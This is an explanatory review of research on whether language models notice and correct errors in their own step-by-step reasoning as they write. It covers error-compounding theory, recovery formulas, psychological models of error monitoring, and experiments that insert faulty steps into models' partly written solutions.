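# Do language models catch their own reasoning errors as they write?

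## How a model writes its reasoning, and what counts as catching an error

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a question takes several steps, current models usually write them out before answering, and each step builds on the earlier ones. A wrong number in the third line can therefore make the fourth wrong too. Experiments can test whether the model notices such a mistake while it is still writing, without anyone pointing it out, but the result depends heavily on what counts as noticing.

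A pay calculation helps distinguish these meanings. Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of her week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and this week she worked 45 hours. She earns $400 for the first 40 hours and 5 × $12 = $60 for the other five, for a total of $460. If the written solution uses 1.5 instead of 1.2, her overtime pay becomes 5 × $15 = $75 and the total becomes $475. The problem comes from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the error in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, where they altered partly written solutions and let models finish them.

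### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. A model's context is the text it can draw on at any moment. It includes the question and, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, what the model has written of its response so far.

A model produces each token with a forward pass. It turns every token in the context into a list of numbers, transforms those lists through a fixed stack of layers, and computes a probability for each token it could write next. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Software then draws one token according to the probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The new token joins the end of the context, and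 the next forward pass begins.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k rounds (S₀ is the user's input), M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". Only the text passes from one round to the next. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who, in each interval, can read a whiteboard and add one word. Real systems cache earlier results to save time, but the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

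Sampling can introduce an error by chance. Suppose the correct multiplier is 1.2, and the model gives 1.2 a probability of 97% and 1.5 a probability of 1%. About one run in a hundred will then contain 1.5, even though the computation favoured 1.2. The 1.5 stays in the context with nothing to mark it as a chance error, and later steps can use it like any other number.

The model also can't delete the 1.5. In ordinary generation, it can reread the number, contradict it and redo the calculation further down, but both versions stay in the context. Deleting text requires other software, such as Anthropic's systems that can condense the early part of a long conversation or drop the reasoning from previous turns. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a framework in which the model writes one separate thought at a time, so that after an error the framework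 can go back to the faulty thought and sample a different one. These interventions fall outside a single pass, defined here as one uninterrupted generation with no new prompt, tool result or outside feedback.

How hard an error is to catch depends partly on what else is in the context. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates copying errors, where the right value appears earlier in the text, from calculation errors, where the value is wrong the first time it appears. Writing 1.5 for 1.2 is a copying error, and comparing it with the question exposes it. If the solution had instead contained 5 × $12 = $65, the correct 60 would not appear earlier, and the model would have to redo the multiplication. A calculation error that the text has already repeated should be harder still to catch, because the repetition looks like support. Even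 a copying error may be missed in a long text, since Anthropic reports that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows.

### Chains of thought, and beginnings that someone else wrote

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer, and a trace is one written instance of that reasoning. Users of older models often had to ask for a chain of thought, typically with the words "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write long chains of thought unasked because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard. Levy and colleagues point out that when the standard covers only the final answer, the training does not require the intermediate steps to be true.

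They also argue that the words in a trace may not serve the same purpose for the model as they do for a reader. A program could add ten to every number it writes down and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. Its answers would be right even though its notes looked wrong. Similarly, a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve some purpose other than reconsidering. This is only a possibility, and they allow that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary senses. Still, it is a reason not to treat a written "wait, that's wrong" as a transcript of what happened in the forward pass.

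Much of the evidence relies on prefilling. In a chat, markers in the context separate the user's turn from the model's. An experimenter who prefills writes the opening of the model's turn, and the model continues from there as if it had written those words itself. Prefilling lets researchers place an inserted error, such as the 1.5, at a known position. A natural error is one the model makes itself in ordinary generation, and researchers have to find it before they can study how the model responds to it.

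Most closed models do not allow prefilling, according to *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025). Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* explained how to do it with earlier Claude models, though not in their extended reasoning mode. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error when someone tries it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Outsiders therefore cannot use prefilling to run the test on that model, and the published results on inserted errors come largely from older closed models and from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

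### Four ways to go on from a wrong step

Suppose the trace now contains the line "1.5 × $10 = $15". It might continue in any of these ways:

| How the text continues | Total | Flags the error? | Recovers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But the multiplier is 1.2, not 1.5, so overtime pays $12. Five hours make $60." | $460 | Yes | Yes |
| "Five hours of overtime at $12 make $60." | $460 | No | Yes |
| "Five hours of overtime at $15 make $75." | $475 | No | No |
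| "The 1.5 is wrong. Overtime pays $1.20 extra, so $11.20. Five hours make $56." | $456 | Yes | No |

The top row condenses what LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote in the experiment by Silver and colleagues. The other rows are illustrations, but the experiment produced similar real cases. Nemo 12B, a small model, continued from a line that wrongly gave 20 servings of ice cream per carton, then divided by the correct 15 without mentioning the error. QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, accepted a download speed of 5 GB a minute instead of the question's 2 and answered 76 minutes instead of 160. In a pension problem, LLaMA flagged a wrong percentage, corrected it and reached the correct $25,000, but then abandoned that for $37,500.

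Detection, the broadest term, means any sign, in text or activations, that the model distinguishes a wrong step from a sound one, such as a remark that the total looks too high. Localisation means identifying the first wrong step. Flagging means saying in the text that a particular step is wrong. Correction means replacing the wrong step with a right one, and recovery means reaching the right answer by any route. In the $456 continuation, the model locates and flags the error, but its correction fails. In the $475 continuation, the $15 rate becomes an unflagged false premise, which is a false statement that later steps treat as established. The unexplained switch to $12 is a silent recovery. Yee and colleagues call a recovery "faithful" if the text identifies the error and "unfaithful" otherwise.

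Models that recognise more of their errors do not always fix more of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave older models their own wrong solutions in a second pass. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of them as wrong, yet fixed 29% when told to check its work. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% and fixed 27%. Li suggests that some models reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without recognising the error.

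The 82% also needs care because Li computed detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. Any measure of detection therefore needs a companion measure of false alarms, meaning doubts about correct steps. False alarms are easy to find. In one trace from Silver and colleagues, QwQ 32B Preview repaired an inserted error, reached the right answer of 540 metres, and then wrote, "Wait, but that seems too straightforward." It went on to confirm the same answer several times. Counting each "wait" as a detected error would overstate how many errors the model caught.

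### Where a check can happen

A model could catch the 1.5 during the forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. The 1.5 in the solution and the 1.2 in the question are both available then, and the mismatch can raise the probability of "However", or of $12. The mismatch can also leave a trace in the activations without changing the text. To look for such signals, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from a model's activations.

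The model can also check for the error later in the same text. It may carry the error for several lines, arrive at $475, and only then write out a comparison with the question. Each forward pass has a fixed depth, so a check that needs many steps has to be written out over many tokens.

The check can also happen in a separate process, such as a second pass by the same model, a different model, a calculator, or a probe whose reading a program acts on. This separation is easy to overlook in current products. Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2, in a coding product at higher effort levels, starting subagents (further model runs that it assigns tasks) to review its own work. Each review is a separate run examining the first run's output, though to a user it looks like one system checking itself. If the review finds an error, that does not show that the first run detected any errors as it wrote.

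### Counting recoveries

A recovery rate is the number of recoveries divided by the number of traces that contained an error. For example, a model that makes an error in 50 of 1,000 traces and recovers in 20 of those has a recovery rate of 40%. A weaker model that makes an error in 400 of 1,000 traces and recovers in 80 has a rate of 20%. Dividing by all traces instead would be misleading, because it would give 2% and 8% and make the weaker model appear four times better at recovering.

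When researchers insert errors, they know in advance how many the model has to correct, provided that the errors matter. Yee and colleagues checked by hand that each altered number would change the final answer if the model carried it through. Without that check, they would have counted a harmless error followed by a right answer as a recovery.

Even when an error is consequential, a right answer does not prove that the model detected it. The model may have worked out the overtime rate again from the question, without using the 1.5. A later error may have cancelled the earlier one. Or the model may have seen the problem in training and remembered the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that a search for silent corrections of natural errors found only cases probably caused by such contamination. Silver and colleagues told their automatic grader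 to ignore faulty reasoning and judge only the final answer, so their success rates combine flagged and silent recoveries. A wrong answer does not prove that the model missed the error either, as the $456 continuation shows.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what a process that only adds tokens is able to catch under stated assumptions, but not how often a real model catches its errors. Inserting errors lets researchers measure this rate, because they know where each error is and how many there are. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself, a concern that Silver and colleagues raise about their own method. A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it or may have the knowledge and not use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by placing the same error in the model's turn and then in the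 user's, since a model that corrects the user's version evidently has the knowledge to correct its own.

Ordinary reasoning traces show the errors models naturally make and how often they make them, but only if an annotator or grader finds those errors. Studies of error propagation mainly measure the harm done when a false premise goes unflagged, rather than the model's ability to catch it. Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy, but that statement is itself generated text and may depend as much on how the problem looks as on any check of the steps.

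Activations can show that a model distinguishes right steps from wrong ones even when its text doesn't. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the writing changes. Separate checkers show which errors could have been caught from the written reasoning, and so how much the model missed as it wrote.

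## What theory says a single stream of reasoning can notice

### Compounding errors

A well-known argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that long written reasoning must eventually go wrong. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is right 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded on a slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

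The same algebra applies to reasoning steps. If each step is right with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the horizon H, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. The formula that suggests long outputs are almost bound to fail therefore also implies that a small gain in step accuracy allows outputs ten times as long.

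Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that every error is fatal. In their main experiment, models kept a running sum of numbers that they looked up in a supplied list, one number per turn, without writing any reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was almost perfect on the first step but fell below even odds within 15 turns. Its step accuracy had dropped along the way, partly because earlier errors in the context made new ones more likely, an effect that did not appear in reasoning models. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

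The definition of an error also matters. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the argument formally for a problem with a single correct response, so any departure from that response counts as failure, even if the model later corrects it. A model that wrote 1.5 in the pay problem, retracted it and arrived at $460 would already have failed at the 1.5.

Nor do all tokens carry the same risk. A wrong number can ruin a solution, while an odd choice of synonym usually can't. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split the n tokens into k key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or on knowledge, and n − k others with a much lower error rate:

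P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

One paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only these "key tokens" can go wrong, a 1,000-token text has 90 of them, and at a 1% error rate each, the chance of no errors is 40%. If all 1,000 tokens could go wrong at that rate, the chance would be 0.004%. The paper also hypothesises that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, or even stops growing, so that longer texts lose little reliability. It concedes that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark. The hypothesis looks doubtful for calculation, because a running sum of 1,000 numbers needs at least 1,000 key tokens.

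### Adding recovery

Suppose now that a model recovers from each error with probability r. A step can end well because it was right the first time, with probability 1 − e, or because the model repaired it later, with probability er. That leaves a probability of e(1 − r) for an error that stays unrepaired, and success over n steps is about

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e at 1%, the formula gives these results:

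| Recovery rate r | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | 139 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

Repairing 90% of errors helps as much as making 90% fewer. But with a constant recovery rate r, the chance of success still decays exponentially as the chain gets longer, only more slowly. At r = 0.9, a chain of 1,000 steps has the same 37% chance of success as a chain of 100 steps with no recovery.

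The formula also assumes that a repair takes no extra steps and fully fixes the error. It leaves out the further errors a wrong step can cause before it is repaired, and the effects of false alarms. And it uses the same r for every error, although some errors are much easier to catch than others.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but treats the assumption that errors are independent and unrecoverable as an empirical question. If a formula that allows for recovery fits a system's results better than (1 − e)ⁿ does, LeCun's argument is wrong about that system. Miranda is considering systems where a verifier guides generation, so a better fit there would not show that the model caught its errors unaided.

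The forum reply *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that the problem lies in the training data rather than in token-by-token generation. It argues that a model trained on many of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, would recover from small deviations. Having people write the corrections would be impractical because they would have to annotate an enormous amount of model output. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model produces its own errors during training, and a trace that recovers from one can still earn the reward.

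### What success on long tasks implies

Current models do complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that it predicts the model will complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours as of May 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours, and a task of that length has 1,000 necessary steps, or one for every 97 seconds of human work. To succeed half the time, the model can have only about a 0.07% chance of an uncorrected failure at each step, since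 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.5.

The figure of 1,000 steps is an assumption. With 100 steps the allowance would be 0.7%, and with 10,000 it would be 0.007%. Human hours also don't convert into steps at a fixed rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but climbs steadily after that. The horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If steps scale with hours, that shift would put the allowance between 0.03% and 0.16%, which is still very low.

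A single failure rate per step describes agents poorly because failures cluster by task. METR tested an agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run were an independent coin toss, the agent would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of tasks. So some of the failures probably occur because the agent can't do something the task requires, rather than because of a small random chance of error at each step.

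Even an exact figure for uncorrected failures would not show whether the model makes many errors or where it catches them. A rate of 0.07% could come from a model that errs on 0.07% of steps and never recovers, or from one that errs on 7% of steps and recovers from 99% of those errors.

METR's agents also get outside help from a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results. A failed test or an error message can reveal a mistake the model missed, and once such a result arrives, the process is no longer a single pass. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps and catches half of those errors as it writes. Tests that catch 86% of the rest would leave errors uncorrected on 0.07% of steps. If the model caught nothing as it wrote, tests that caught 93% of its errors would produce the same figure. Long time horizons are therefore good evidence against LeCun's formula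 as a description of whole agents, but they can't show whether the model catches its own errors as it writes.

### Slips and mistaken beliefs

A model's chance of recovering from an error depends on why it made the error. In the pay problem, the model might write 1.5 by chance even though its probabilities favour 1.2. This is a sampling slip, and the same model may reject the 1.5 when it rereads the line alongside the question.

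Another model might misread "1.2 times the rate" as an extra $1.20 an hour. It would write an overtime rate of $11.20 nearly every time, and it would tend to accept that figure on rereading because the same misreading would affect its check. The model has a mistaken belief in the limited sense that it consistently favours a false statement.

Fresh samples help tell the two apart. Arbuzov and colleagues draw a similar line between errors that vary from one sample to the next and systematic errors that come from gaps in knowledge. Taking a majority vote over many samples, a method called self-consistency, removes much of the variable kind, and they cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K. But if 90 of 100 fresh solutions give $11.20, the vote selects that wrong answer, and a single fresh attempt would give a different one only one time in ten.

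Voting uses several generations, so it is a separate check, but a model that redoes a step within its own text faces the same limit. It may do worse, because the first answer is in the context and can influence the second.

A third kind of error is the hasty guess, which a model makes when it answers with too little computation. A forward pass can do only so much, so if a model has to give 17 × 24 at once, its most likely answer may be wrong. The same model may get 408 when it writes out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them. Setting the temperature to zero would remove sampling slips but not hasty guesses or mistaken beliefs.

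### First- and second-order monitoring

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. In the 1960s, Patrick Rabbitt found that people pressing keys in rapid choice tasks often corrected a wrong press almost immediately, without being told it was wrong. This is puzzling at first, because someone with evidence that a press was wrong might be expected not to make it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several mathematical models of how people judge their own choices.

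In a first-order model, the same internal signal produces both the choice and the confidence in it. Suppose a person has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right. The signal averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and the person answers "right" whenever the signal is above zero. On one trial the pattern moves left, but noise pushes the signal to +0.05, so the person wrongly answers "right". Given that signal, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the answer is correct at 52.5%.

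A person who answers "right" may have low confidence, but it can never fall below 50%, because a signal that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left". The person can be unsure of the answer but can't conclude that it is probably wrong.

Evidence that arrives after the choice can push confidence below this floor. If a second reading is −0.8, the two readings together give the choice only an 18% chance of being right, so the person can detect the error. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. According to *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, the brain keeps accumulating evidence after a decision even without new sensory input.

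In a second-order model, confidence is based on its own signal, which is partly independent of the signal behind the choice. The person uses it to judge the choice much as they would judge someone else's. Error detection improves as this second signal becomes more accurate and worsens as it becomes more correlated with the first. If the two signals are identical, the model reduces to the first-order case and can no longer detect errors.

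The choice also counts as evidence in this model. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, a person whose second signal is neutral is still about 70% confident in their answer, because their answers are usually right. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports experimental support for a role of the action. People judged their own accuracy better when they had information about the response they had made.

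The comparison between people and transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, works best for sampling slips, in which the random choice of the next token produces an error. A model that has written a stray 1.5 can still check it against the question, rather like a person who has hit the wrong key. Writing further steps resembles postdecisional processing, the processing that continues after a person makes a choice, because it applies more computation to the same question.

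Errors that come from a mistaken belief should be harder to notice. The same network produces and judges the step from the same context, so the two processes are likely to be closely correlated, and Fleming and Daw's model predicts poor detection in that case. The model may also treat the written step as evidence that the step is correct, as a person does with their own answer, since later statements in most of its training text build on earlier ones rather than reject them.

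The comparison has limits. The 50% floor applies only to a choice between two options. A model choosing among thousands of tokens can give one token a probability of 30% and every other token less. Two pathways in a brain can also have different noise, whereas repeating the same forward pass on the same tokens gives essentially the same result. A partly independent check inside a language model would have to come from different parts of the network or from a different route to the answer, such as checking a subtraction by adding. The model must also have learned to write a correction when the check fails.

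### Reflection as a search for the first wrong step

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun objects that a pure language model does no search, which he argues needs one component to propose possible steps and a second to evaluate them. The three limits of language models he lists there do not include compounding errors.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse a single model that attempts a solution, reflects on what went wrong and tries again, all in one growing text, so its failed attempts stay in its context. In their theory, reflection means localisation, in which the model marks a particular step as invalid.

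Finding an error at an earlier step rules out more possible solutions. A problem with 20 steps and two options at each has 1,048,576 possible solutions. Rejecting a wrong first step eliminates half of them, whereas rejecting one complete solution eliminates only that one.

Their main theorem says how many attempts the model needs in order to find a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number is at most about

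nWm + (nW / qη) × ln(1/γ) + (1/q²) × ln(1/δ)

Here n is the number of steps and W is the number of options at each step. After a wrong opening has appeared in m failed attempts, the model must identify the first wrong step with probability at least q. Each time it marks a step as invalid, it must become less likely to take that step again, by an amount set by η. Whenever it is on a correct path, it must give the correct next steps a total probability of at least γ. This can be small, since a γ of one in a thousand contributes a factor of only about 7, the natural logarithm of 1,000. With the other quantities fixed, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to n and W, whereas the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially with n.

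This advantage disappears if the model locates errors too late in the solution. Suppose reflection finds errors only in the second half of a solution until it has eliminated all of them there. If every wrong path keeps branching, the chance of getting the first step right does not improve during the first 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, which for a 40-step problem is more than a million. A bounded delay between the first error and the step that the model marks is less damaging, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the delay. Wrongly marking correct steps is also less damaging, because the number of attempts grows only in proportion to how often each step is wrongly marked.

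In the procedure the theory describes, the model reflects only on incorrect solutions and stops when it reaches a correct one. This assumes that something can already tell the two apart, which is difficult when the model holds a mistaken belief. Repeated failures also don't help locate the error if the model accepts the same wrong step each time.

Wolf and colleagues tested the localisation assumption on Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They gave it arithmetic chains and solved equations, each with one inserted error, and asked it to identify the earliest incorrect step. It picked the correct step in a non-trivial share of cases, and occasionally picked a much later one. This shows that the model has some ability to locate an error on request, but not that it would look for one unprompted while writing.

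They also studied a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. About every 1,000 tokens, they estimated how often the model would reach the right answer if it continued from that point. In successful traces this rate generally rose, with some reversals, while in unsuccessful ones it stayed low and erratic. Most self-corrections changed the rate only slightly, though some made success less likely and a few made it much more likely. Many unsuccessful traces repeatedly returned to lines of reasoning that the model had already rejected, which the theorem assumes will not happen.

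## Errors inserted into a model's reasoning

An experimenter can test whether a model catches errors by inserting one into a step of a partly written solution. The experimenter then prefills the model's turn with the altered solution, lets the model continue, and grades its final answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, testing a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of each reasoning trace to contain a mistake. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population that has at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The assistant model then took 20% of 30%, got 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67% instead of the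 correct 7.2%.

Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning and measured how often its answer changed, to test whether the answer depends on that reasoning at all. Averaged over the position of the mistake, the answer changed in roughly half of cases on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and in about 7% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. They took an unchanged answer to mean that the model might not be using its reasoning, whereas later studies count it as a recovery. On ARC Easy the model scored 96% with or without a chain of thought, so it could have reached the right answer without detecting the mistake.

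### One changed value in a short solution

Silver and colleagues used the method to test whether models correct errors. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and LLaMA 3.1 405B, which was not among the seven, introduced one error. LLaMA 3.1 405B was told to make a small change that would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it, such as swapping multiplication for division, moving a decimal point, or turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". The original model then finished the solution, and LLaMA 3.1 405B graded the answer. In a second version, LLaMA 3.1 405B also wrote the openings, so all seven models were given the same errors in text they had not written.

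Accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, was as follows:

| Model | No error | Error in own text | Error in borrowed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

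Only QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models. The percentages cover all problems, including those a model would have got wrong anyway. Dividing the third column by the second gives a rough recovery rate on the model's own text: 12% for Command R7B, 45% for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 93% for R1.

Some corrections came only after the error had produced an odd result. One problem describes a building with 15 floors of 8 units each, three quarters of them occupied. The altered opening gave 6 units per floor, or 90 in all. LLaMA 3.3 70B calculated that 67.5 units were occupied, wrote that half a unit makes no sense, and went back to the question to find the right number. If the altered opening had given 4 units per floor, the result would have been 45, a plausible number that would not have exposed the error. In another problem, Qwen 2.5 72B used a false 50% discount to calculate a final price of $50.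 It then compared the discount with the 30% in the question, started again, and reached $70.

QwQ's results depended heavily on whether it had written the opening itself. It scored 66.4% when the error was in its own text and 24.0% when the error was in text it hadn't written, while no other model's two scores differed by more than about four points. After reading QwQ's continuations, Silver and colleagues concluded that it starts questioning itself only if the preceding text resembles its own style. They suggest that reinforcement learning made its ability to reason well depend on a particular writing style. R1 resumed effective reasoning whether or not it had written the opening.

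### A wrong step in a long trace

Reasoning models write traces far longer than 100 tokens, which gives them more room to check earlier steps. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, made one of seven changes there, and sampled eight continuations. They used 600 problems from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic, all of which all nine models had solved.

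The table gives success rates in mathematics for three of the models. In each cell, the first figure is for a change made 10% of the way through the trace, and the second is for a change made 90% of the way through. The R1-Distill models are smaller than R1 and were trained on its output.

| Change | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 85.1%, 96.2% | 99.0%, 99.8% | 99.4%, 98.9% |
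| Wrong step | 81.6%, 93.3% | 98.8%, 99.7% | 99.4%, 98.7% |
| Invented mathematical fact | 82.9%, 93.7% | 99.0%, 99.7% | 99.6%, 98.3% |
| Random characters | 80.2%, 92.8% | 98.8%, 99.6% | 98.5%, 97.8% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | 73.0%, 83.1% | 98.0%, 99.1% | 84.7%, 76.5% |
| Opening of unrelated reasoning | 82.5%, 87.4% | 91.8%, 98.8% | 96.6%, 87.7% |
| Rewording of all text so far | 79.1%, 94.5% | 81.3%, 96.9% | 99.1%, 99.1% |

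The two larger models almost always recovered from wrong steps and invented facts. In one problem, the task was to find a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than 9N. The invented fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the relation in the question.

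The correct step in the first row is a control. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had solved all these problems before, but it solved them 85.1% of the time after an inserted correct step at the 10% mark. A wrong step at the same place lowered that by only 3.5 points, so most of the model's failures after a wrong step had little to do with the error.

Von Recum and colleagues report that early changes generally do more damage than late ones. For the 1.5B model, success after a wrong step was 11.7 points higher at the 90% mark than at the 10% mark, but it also rose by 11.1 points in the control, where the inserted step was correct. This is probably because an early cut leaves the model more reasoning to write again, with more chances to go wrong, so an early error isn't necessarily harder to catch.

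Repeated errors hurt weak models more than strong ones. In the logic problems, the experimenters inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the 1.5B model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. When the two models swapped altered traces, recovery still depended mainly on which model continued the text. QwQ-32B succeeded 97.1% of the time when continuing the 1.5B model's traces, and the 1.5B model succeeded 67.1% of the time with QwQ-32B's.

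### Doubt, rewording and the cost of recovery

Models often wrote something like "Wait, no" directly after an insertion. To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a classifier mark sentences that suggested an error or irrelevant material in the preceding text. The classifier marked 15.3% of sentences in unaltered traces. The share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer.

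They describe doubt as a central recovery mechanism, but their test of adding the word "Wait" after a change only partly supports this. In the logic problems, they counted how often at least five of the eight continuations were right. Adding "Wait" raised that share by about one percentage point or less after wrong steps and invented facts, where there was little room for improvement. It raised the share by 20.5 points when they inserted the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning 10% of the way through. Adding "Wait" evidently helps a model return to the question, but these figures can't show whether it helps a model find a mistake in a calculation.

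Rewording the reasoning harmed some models more than inserting a real error did. Another model rewrote all the text up to the cut, with instructions to preserve every piece of information. When the text was cut and reworded at the 10% mark, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 98.8% after a wrong step. The rewriting had removed much of the hedging and self-questioning. Only 6.8% of sentences in the reworded text expressed doubt, and the models continued in that style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces also became about 60% shorter.

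Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning. GPT-5.1 compared 100 of the mathematical rewordings with the originals and judged 93 equivalent. Even if the other 7% always led to wrong answers, they would explain less than half of the 14B model's loss. But the effect varied by model. QwQ-32B, released after the Preview version that did badly on borrowed text, lost almost nothing.

Recovery can also take a lot of extra writing. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened traces by 218% to 239% on average, depending on its position. A wrong step added much less for eight of the nine models, an average of 16%. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces about five times as long after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one, so the extra length was not due to correcting an error.

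### Which errors models carry forward

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compares error types across 13 models, including closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model received the opening of a reference solution to a GSM8K problem, either intact or altered in one of five ways, and completed it. The comparison used 100 problems for each type of alteration.

Inserting a false calculation, such as "9 × 4 = 15" with no correct value beside it, lowered accuracy the most, by 18 points on average. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. Among larger models, GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it. With 100 problems, a difference of a point or two means little.

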